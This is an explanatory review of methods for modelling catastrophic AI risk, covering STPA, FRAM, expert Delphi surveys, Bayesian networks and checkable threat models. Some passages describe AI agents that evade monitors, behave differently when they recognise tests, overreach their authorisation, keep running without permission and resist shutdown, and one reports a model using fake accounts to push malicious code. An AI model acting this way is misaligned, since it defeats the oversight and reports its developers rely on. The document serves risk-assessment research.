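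Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards from that permission, they might find that a bad update would affect patients before anybody saw the ratings. Working backwards from a death in the waiting room, they might reach the staff shortage, which is unrelated to the model and which they could easily miss when working forwards. They also note how a harm could grow along the pathway through what Wisakanto and colleagues call "propagation operators". One of these is correlation, as when forty hospitals install the same update and all forty may fail in the same week.

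Analysts are more likely to find unfamiliar hazards if they start from what a system can do than if they start from risks that people already discuss. They still need imagination, and they may have many combinations to consider. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that harm often comes from two or more capabilities interacting, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs of them.

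### Chin's dimensions and pathways

Chin takes six catastrophic risks that people already discuss and describes each in two ways, by its characteristics and by its pathway. Competency, one of the seven dimensions, separates unwanted success from failure. The others are:

- Intent: whether somebody means to cause harm
- Entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both
- Polarity: whether it involves one agent or several interacting ones
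- Linearity: whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades
- Reach: whether the harm falls mainly on those involved or on third parties
- Order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of some other effect

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
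| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Varies | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Varies | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Varies | Multiple | Non-linear | Internal | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Varies | Varies | Varies | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Varies | Varies | Varies | Non-linear | External | Second |

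The dimensions help to choose safeguards for several risks at once. For example, Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and STPA for non-linear ones. But some of the classifications are doubtful. Most victims of a biological attack would have no part in the activity that caused it, so it is hard to see why Chin classifies the reach of CBRN risk as internal. For gradual loss of control, Chin's text lists both competency and order as variable, while the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order".

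Chin's pathways each have a hazard, an event and a consequence, with intermediate steps. The environmental one runs as follows:

1. Demand for AI grows.
2. Companies build more energy-intensive data centres, which are the hazard.
3. The data centres increase the use of carbon-intensive energy, which is the event.
4. Carbon emissions rise and damage the environment, which is the consequence.

Early in the pathway, developers could make training and data centres more efficient. Later, governments and energy companies could supply clean power or remove carbon from the air. Chin notes that this harm builds up continuously, so no single event triggers it.

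Chin's environmental pathway is a clear improvement on an entry that just reads "environmental harm", but its last step does not show how much carbon would turn environmental damage into a catastrophe. Chin cites a report that the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8 per cent of the world's energy-related emissions. AI's share would have to grow a great deal before it could cause a climate catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one possible scenario and does not include probabilities.

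### STPA inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary company that uses its own AI agent to write code. Such an agent might change the software that trains, tests or monitors it. They based the company on public documents from leading developers and assumed it already had safeguards such as monitoring, restricted access and human review.

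The analysis began with a method related to STPA for systems still at the concept stage. It treated the developers' published safety frameworks and similar documents as a plan of who should control what, and found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Four important actions, including pausing or restricting the AI and reporting incidents, had no named person or team to carry them out. The plan named somebody who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it.

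The STPA covered three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent. In one of the unsafe commands, the order to stop the agent arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. This could happen because the safety team sees the problem at once but has to wait for approval, or because the warning sits in a queue. The documents describe a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes, which is long enough for an agent to take many actions.

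A third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variations in people's work. It identified four patterns:

- Safeguards weaken together. Exceptions to access rules pile up, staff delete alarms that never go off, and the same reviewers have to check more and more code.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
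- The agent's code gradually fills the company's software and tests, so its habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code.

A catalogue of risks would have entries for loss of control and weak governance, but a company would not learn from either that it has put somebody in charge of expanding deployment and nobody in charge of reducing it. Carlucci and colleagues make a similar point about tests of the model, which could not reveal these problems either, because the problems are not in the model.

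The findings are still only candidates. A missing name in a public document does not prove that nobody at the company holds the role. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently and find different problems. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They did not rank the results because they had no frequency data. Reassuringly, they dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

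In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) had used STPA more generally, to write prompts that help analysts find what could cause a loss of control. They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The triage model, for instance, controls the queue while the hospital controls the model. Their work does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. Many scenarios of existential catastrophe involve at least one of these.

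### What other industries require

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that mature industries often have to model their risks, in line with international standards. All five industries combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic guarantees. A probabilistic rule limits how often something may happen, such as the American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, which Campos and colleagues convert to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. A deterministic rule might require a reactor to stay safe if its largest cooling pipe breaks, however unlikely the break is.

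Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. They suggest that developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the results, and regulators could compare them with a limit set in advance. The deterministic half is harder because developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they cannot derive from its design what it will never do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

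However, some deterministic rules do not require any understanding of the model. For example, the hospital could refuse to use an update until it had passed the audit. Every patient would then have the protection that only those who arrived after the first week had in the original example. Such rules are weaker against a system that can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently.

NASA's history suggests why a legal requirement may be necessary. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, somebody calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back early in the Apollo programme and found it unacceptably low. NASA largely gave up such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the *Challenger* accident in 1986. Six of the seven attempted Moon landings succeeded, so the calculation may have been too pessimistic, but an unwelcome result was a poor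 reason to abandon the method.

### Where the methods break down

The triage model performs one task, so its trees fit on a page. A general-purpose assistant in the same hospital might also write discharge letters, answer relatives' questions and summarise test results, and staff would keep finding new uses for it. Each use needs its own analysis, but nobody can list every use before release.

Campos and colleagues show how a risk model can become outdated. Analysts might assume that an AI system can help with biological weapons only through knowledge it acquired in training. Once systems can read very long documents, they can also use knowledge that a user supplies. Campos and colleagues recommend "open-ended red teaming", in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list of categories, and revising the risk model after each discovery. This helps only with dangers that the testers find.

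Feedback loops pose a different problem. Suppose the supplier retrains the triage model each month on clinicians' final decisions, and clinicians mostly accept the model's ratings. The model's mistakes then become its training data, and the next version repeats them with more confidence. A fault tree cannot represent an effect that becomes its own cause, so Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to cut such loops before drawing the tree. An analyst could instead draw a separate tree for each month. STPA shows the loop directly but does not calculate how quickly the errors would build up. Bayesian networks, which represent how some events change the probability of others, can help with dependence between steps.

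A calculation that treats attempts as independent can be badly wrong when adversaries learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that a criminal whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will use those failures to plan the next one. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If attempts are independent and that chance stays the same, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the criminal learns enough to double the chance after every 20 failures, that probability is about 46 per cent.

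An AI system might be the adversary. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. FRAM does not solve this problem because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a model deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption.

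Finally, some harms have no initiating event. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-ties partly because a gradual loss of control may never have an identifiable trigger. Any starting point an analyst chose would be arbitrary, since the hundredth exception to an access rule, for example, matters no more than the ninety-ninth. FRAM suits such cases better, though it works best when analysts can watch how people work, and only the companies can provide that access. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies track the number and age of exceptions, the time taken to act on an alert, and the amount of AI-written code each reviewer has to check.

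## Attaching probabilities to categories and to steps

The hospital could count the updates that made its triage model worse, but nobody can count pandemics caused with the help of AI, so any estimate of their probability has to rely largely on expert judgement. Researchers can ask experts for the probability of a whole category of risk, such as "dangerous capabilities", or of each step in one pathway, but only the step-by-step estimates show what the experts think would happen.

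### Asking about whole categories

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about categories of AI risk. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

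The categories were the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage of comparable severity, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

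If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These are the results for the five risks they rated as most severe overall:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
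| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual experts disagreed far more widely than the width of these intervals. The intervals also overlap so much that the order of the first four risks means little.

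With pragmatic efforts, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). It stayed at or above 5 per cent for all 24. Environmental harm ties for first place, but only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in it, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. Different people rated different risks, so differences between the estimates partly reflect who gave them.

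The panel's figures may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. These are hard to compare with the panel's figures because one tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least 800 million people.

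Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That percentage covers catastrophes involving either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The conclusion would hold for a million deaths even if the estimates were ten times too high, but it is less obvious for the financial loss.

### What the experts may have been imagining

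Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm. This is a bigger problem than a footnote suggests, because experts can give the same probability while thinking of different events. Suppose two experts both give dangerous capabilities a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but one is thinking of an engineered virus that kills two million people and the other of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and kill nobody. A government that stockpiled vaccines would address only the risk from the virus.

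The thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. In a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who focused on money could therefore give a much higher probability than one who focused on deaths, without being any more pessimistic.

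The estimates that assume pragmatic efforts have a similar weakness. The researchers described these efforts only briefly and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The estimate for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5 to 12 per cent with these efforts, so the experts expected them to help, but a developer cannot tell from this whether to spend money on testing, security or monitoring.

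### Why the category figures cannot be combined

A reader who sees 18 risks with a 10 per cent chance each will probably want to know the chance that at least one happens. Adding the figures would give this chance only if no two of the catastrophes could happen together. The sum is 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, so either some of the catastrophes can happen together or the panels' estimates are inconsistent.

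If the 18 catastrophes were independent, meaning that none of them made any other more or less likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times. The chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But the catastrophes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 20 per cent.

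| Relationship between the 18 catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 85% |
| Possible only if AI development goes badly wrong | 20% |
| All happen or none do | 10% |

One event can also count under several headings. If two companies race to release a new model, one of them skips its safety tests, and terrorists use its model to create a deadly virus, that single catastrophe belongs under competitive dynamics, under dangerous capabilities, and under weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon would plausibly fit the last two categories. They caution that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe occurring and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

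The missing probability can't be calculated from the published averages, because it depends on which catastrophes would happen together, and nobody asked the experts about that. The survey is more useful as a rough guide to what worries experts, though the ranking depends on the question. Overreliance came eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise, but only twentieth in the severity ratings.

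### Estimating each step

Murray and colleagues ask experts narrower questions. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** For a cyberattack, a scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The lists they use allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are plausible and mostly have precedents.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** They divide it into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They then divide the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
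3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. It comes from past incidents, published statistics and advice from specialists.
4. **Choose indicators.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each number.** The experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. After a discussion, they can revise their answers.
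6. **Combine the estimates.** The researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. A computer then draws a value for every number in the model, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation.

For each draw, the calculation is:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The wrong-dose case, with its estimate of ten hospital admissions a year, shows what the last step adds. Suppose there may be either 5,000 or 15,000 wrong doses instead of 10,000, and parents may give either 1 or 3 per cent of them instead of 2 per cent, with all four combinations equally likely. If one in twenty of the affected children still goes to hospital, the number of admissions could be 2.5, 7.5, 7.5 or 22.5. The average is still ten, but the hospital now knows there is a one in four chance of more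 than 20, which matters if it has only 20 beds.

Deciding how finely to divide a scenario is hard. Small steps are easier to match to a test, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues point out that a list of small steps will omit some routes that an expert might have considered when making a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimates describe no coherent attack. This second problem is a smaller-scale version of the one in the Delphi study's footnote.

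To check the baseline, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity specialist to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The specialist objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the check involved only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

A model of this kind would normally include an allowance for unknown routes to the same result. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every route. The students who saw a shortened diagram of car failures made much the same mistake without realising it. Murray and colleagues also warn that they probably underestimate risks in which a few rare events cause most of the damage, because their experts estimate average values and not how much individual attacks vary.

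### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures all harm in dollars. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.

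The estimates took so much work that human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, making 50 sets of answers per round. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and asking it to answer as each one.

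The main findings, based on the simulated experts, were:

- AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs.
- An AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks would increase the damage substantially further.
- No single factor explained the increases. The most important factor varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.
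- There was no consistent sign that AI helped unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

The two exceptions were espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected damage in the models was lower with AI. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. They often replaced the baseline range, which included a small chance of very large values, with a narrower, more symmetrical one. This lowered the average even where they expected AI to make little difference.

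The result for espionage is also hard to reconcile with later evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic investigated and reported on in November 2025. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with little human supervision. It is hard to believe that AI was mostly a hindrance, though the campaign may have done no more damage than human spies would have.

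In the one scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these gaps multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less danger from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

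The human experts were not fully consistent either. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability. But the researchers could find these errors and ask about them, because each answer concerned one number in one scenario. If an expert in the Delphi study had made a similar mistake while thinking about a pathway, nobody could have seen it.

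Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that specialists could identify which estimates they disagree with, and Carlsmith had the same aim in multiplying the probabilities of six premises. The figures seem useful for that purpose. Checking whether they match the damage that attackers actually cause requires evidence from outside the model.

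### Dependence between steps

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In a report on an expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

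An invented example shows how large the error can be. A criminal wants an AI agent to carry out a fraud with five steps, from choosing a victim to collecting the money. Experts give each step a 50 per cent chance of success, so an analyst who assumes independence calculates:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But suppose the experts said 50 per cent because they did not know how capable the agent was. There is an even chance that it is strong and succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, or that it is weak and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance that all five succeed, however, is:

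0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

The analyst's figure of 3 per cent is too low by a factor of more than nine, although every individual estimate was correct.

If the five steps are instead alternative routes, any one of which would be enough, assuming independence makes the estimate too high. It gives a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, when the correct figure is 70 per cent. The 85 per cent figure for the 18 categories is probably too high for the same reason.

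Murray and colleagues' method avoids some of this error because the experts assume a particular level of AI capability. In the fraud example, they would give one set of answers for a strong agent and another for a weak one. The chance of completing the fraud would be 59 per cent for the strong agent and almost zero for the weak one, which average to the correct 30 per cent. The method works only as well as the benchmark measures the relevant ability. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access, matters in several of the scenarios, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it.

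In the study of cyberattacks, the experts also assumed that the previous step had succeeded. This improves the estimate because success at one step is evidence that the agent is strong. In the example, success at one step raises the chance of success at the next from 50 to 82 per cent, so the chance of completing all five steps is 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or about 23 per cent. That is much better than 3 per cent but still too low, because an agent that has completed four steps is more likely to be strong than one known only to have completed the latest step.

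Murray and colleagues treat an assumption about the previous step as equivalent to one about all the earlier steps. The two are equivalent if an attacker can reach a step only by completing every earlier one and the experts keep this in mind. Otherwise, the estimates leave out some of the dependence between steps.

Accounting fully for dependence would require many more estimates. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Experts who struggle to estimate ten numbers are unlikely to do better with 45 correlations, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the uncertainty these correlations add can defeat the purpose of including them. It may be better to use fewer steps, or to identify the one or two common causes that matter most.

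Some common causes affect the number of attackers as well as the chance that an attack works. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not link the two, although more people would presumably try if attacks became easier. If AI doubled both, the expected damage would be four times as high. An expert who estimated the number of attackers without considering their improved chances would miss part of that increase.

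### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram used to calculate probabilities when events depend on each other. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from causes to their effects. A table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. In the fraud example, the agent's strength would be one node, with an arrow to each of the five steps.

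Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to set thresholds for when an AI system would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They want quantitative thresholds and object that many existing ones rely only on capability tests or a narrow range of scenarios. In their example, phishing, AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim and help criminals send more of them, but it can also help defenders block them. Researchers can include both effects in a network and use it to estimate whether the overall risk has passed the threshold.

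One advantage of a network is that evidence about one variable changes the estimates for others. If a tester sees the fraud agent complete the first step, the chance that the agent is strong rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the chance that it will complete the other four steps becomes 59 per cent. An analyst who assumed that the steps were independent would still put that chance at 6 per cent.

Networks can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores, incident reports and expert opinion. Defences can have their own nodes, so an analyst can estimate how much the risk would fall if more companies used a better filter. If the network's estimates are sound, this is more useful to a government than the Delphi study's single figure for unspecified "pragmatic" efforts.

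The main disadvantage is the number of estimates required. If an event and all its causes are yes-or-no variables, an event with three causes needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, and an event with ten causes needs 1,024. Analysts can reduce the number by assuming that causes act separately, but that brings back some of the simplifications the network was meant to avoid. Past data are too scarce to supply most of these probabilities, so experts would have to estimate them.

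Like fault trees, standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. A loop arises, for example, when a better filter leads criminals to change their messages, which leads defenders to change the filter again. Giving each month its own set of nodes avoids the loop but multiplies the number of estimates needed. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models show one likely attack against a fixed defence. Such a model can soon be out of date, because both sides change their methods from month to month.

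This proposal is closer to Murray and colleagues' method than the workshop report's contrast between them suggests, since both use a Bayesian network to combine estimates. Murray and colleagues' network follows the stages of a particular attack, whereas Jackson and colleagues start from the wider set of conditions that determine whether the risk is acceptable. The cyberattack network is also deliberately sparse. It can be used to estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one stage changes the chance of success at any other, which the fraud example did show.

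Participants in the workshop expected the field to need several models rather than one. Two models' estimates of the annual damage from phishing might differ by a factor of ten, while both predict that better filters would reduce it more than staff training would. A company choosing between filters and training could act on that shared prediction, but a regulator deciding whether the damage exceeded a legal limit would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

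### What agreement between language models shows

If language models can stand in for experts on single steps, researchers could also ask them for the probability of the final outcome. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (November 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The question came from a survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its settings, and Kauk averaged the answers.

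| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models' answers were much closer together than the researchers' answers. Averaging five answers narrows the models' range somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached their answers separately, because they probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question. That would make their agreement less impressive. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions, possibly in similar ways.

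Shared errors greatly reduce the value of additional opinions. If the errors of every pair of estimates have the same correlation ρ, then the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, so this only illustrates why a large number of models may add little. The same problem affects the five simulated cybersecurity experts, which were all the same model with different profiles. Their answers varied less than those of the human experts.

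More expensive models produced higher estimates, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so better reasoning may lead to higher estimates, but differences in training could also explain the pattern. Newer models did not produce higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were more similar to one another, as one would expect if they shared more training data.

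Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of their answers. But they had to pick one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe. The question also didn't specify a pathway, so an answer of 10 per cent might combine the probabilities of a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence and a war, or it might just repeat a number from a survey.

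Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI also risks circularity. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may be better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which could bias their answers. They do not rule out using simulated experts, since few people specialise in both AI and cybersecurity, but they want human oversight and checks against outside evidence.

Kauk proposes testing whether models would give similar answers if developers left published estimates of the risk out of their training data. If the answers then varied more, the models that agreed on 10 per cent were probably repeating those estimates. If the answers stayed close together, the models might still share other sources or habits of reasoning, and researchers would need to ask them about individual steps to find out which.

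## How a threat model can be checked against evidence

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor way to test an estimate of its risk. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, if the pessimist is right, and 99.5 per cent if the optimist is right. Five such years would favour the optimist's estimate by a ratio of only 1.7 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Researchers can instead look now for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, because most of them would come before it and some would happen often.

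### What makes a step checkable

A step in a threat model is checkable if its author supplies four things:

- an observable, which a tester or investigator can measure or record
- a result that would count against the step
- a time frame, since otherwise the author can always move a failed prediction into the future
- the assumptions that would void the check if they turned out to be false.

A void check does not refute the step it was meant to test. If a hospital switches off its AI triage model for a year and no patients are delayed, the result does not count against the claim that bad updates delay treatment, because the model was not in use.

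The claim that "advanced AI agents could escape human control" comes with none of these. If no agent escapes, a believer can reply that agents are not advanced enough yet. If one misbehaves but stops when told to, both sides can cite it. One way to make the claim checkable is to narrow it to rogue deployment, in which AI agents keep running without their company's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by an independent group that evaluates AI models. Here is a version with invented dates and thresholds:

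| Step | Observable | Would count against it | By the end of | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach: an agent goes beyond what its users authorised | Logs of agents with tasks they cannot complete within the rules | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tasks lead to overreach | 2027 | Agents recognise the tasks as tests |
| Access: it gets into a system that nobody gave it | Investigations of break-ins | Agents that try nearly always fail | 2027 | The test systems had better defences than real ones |
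| Independence: it uses this access to keep running after its task ends | Copies of the agent that no employee started | Agents with such access stop when the task ends | 2028 | The tasks gave agents no reason to continue |
| Evasion: staff do not notice for a month | Drills in which testers plant a rogue agent | Staff find 99 per cent of planted agents within a day | 2028 | A real rogue agent would hide better |
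| Persistence: staff notice but cannot shut it down | Shutdown drills | Every drill succeeds within an hour | 2028 | The agent runs on computers the company cannot reach |

All five steps have to happen, so strong evidence against any one of them would rule out this pathway, though not other routes, such as people gradually handing over authority. Evidence for only four would leave the pathway unproved. The pathway also ends with some agents that one company cannot switch off, which is far short of a permanent loss of human influence. People will disagree about the thresholds, such as whether staff should find a planted agent within a day or an hour, but they can measure how long it takes.

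### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability tests are best at showing whether a system could take a step. They become less useful once they are saturated, when models solve nearly all the tasks. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not how far the ability extends or that a more dangerous one is absent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research are now saturated. Anthropic still rates that risk as low, but with less confidence.

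Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test and act differently. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and overreaches in 1 per cent of those, but overreaches in 10 per cent of real tasks and unrecognised tests. Testers will see a rate of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per cent. If the next version behaves no better but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the observed rate will fall to about 1.5 per cent, and testers may credit the drop to better training.

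Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, have had a real dispute of this kind. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

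Uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who do not. Jackson and colleagues mention studies that measure how much better novice hackers do at a set challenge when they have unrestricted access to a model. If 15 out of 100 novices succeed without AI and 40 out of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI caused the difference. But volunteers at a set challenge do not risk arrest, and the result does not measure how many people would attempt a real attack. These studies are also less useful for assessing loss of control, where the AI system is not helping a human attacker.

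Comparing people who use AI with people who have none is becoming harder. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected that attacks carried out without advanced AI would become difficult to identify as AI spread into ordinary work. Past records would then no longer provide a baseline, and recruiting participants for uplift studies might be the only way to get one. Even those studies may overstate the uplift, because a programmer who has relied on AI for years may do worse without it than they would have done in 2020.

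Incident records can prove that a step is possible, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often it happens, because reporting has gaps. Jackson and colleagues point out that public trackers of software flaws usually do not record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it.

Backtesting means running a model on past data and comparing its results with what happened. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against records of past floods. If the hospital's risk model predicts 12 delayed sepsis patients for last year and the records show 30, the model is probably missing something. A match would be weaker evidence than it seems, because errors can cancel out. A model that assumes twice as many bad updates as there are, and half as many trusting clinicians, will predict the right total but underestimate the benefit of retraining the clinicians. Backtesting therefore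 works better when the records cover each step as well as the final harm. Even in cybersecurity, estimates of past damage vary so much between sources that the workshop's participants considered backtesting difficult.

### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. They focused on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues listed open questions from the discussion and their own later analysis, but did not try to answer them.

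They found no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where attack methods are relatively well catalogued. Many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose a regulator limits expected damage to $5 billion a year, and a model covers only phishing and ransomware. An estimate of $6 billion from those two could show that a system exceeds the limit, but an estimate of $2 billion could not show that the system is within it.

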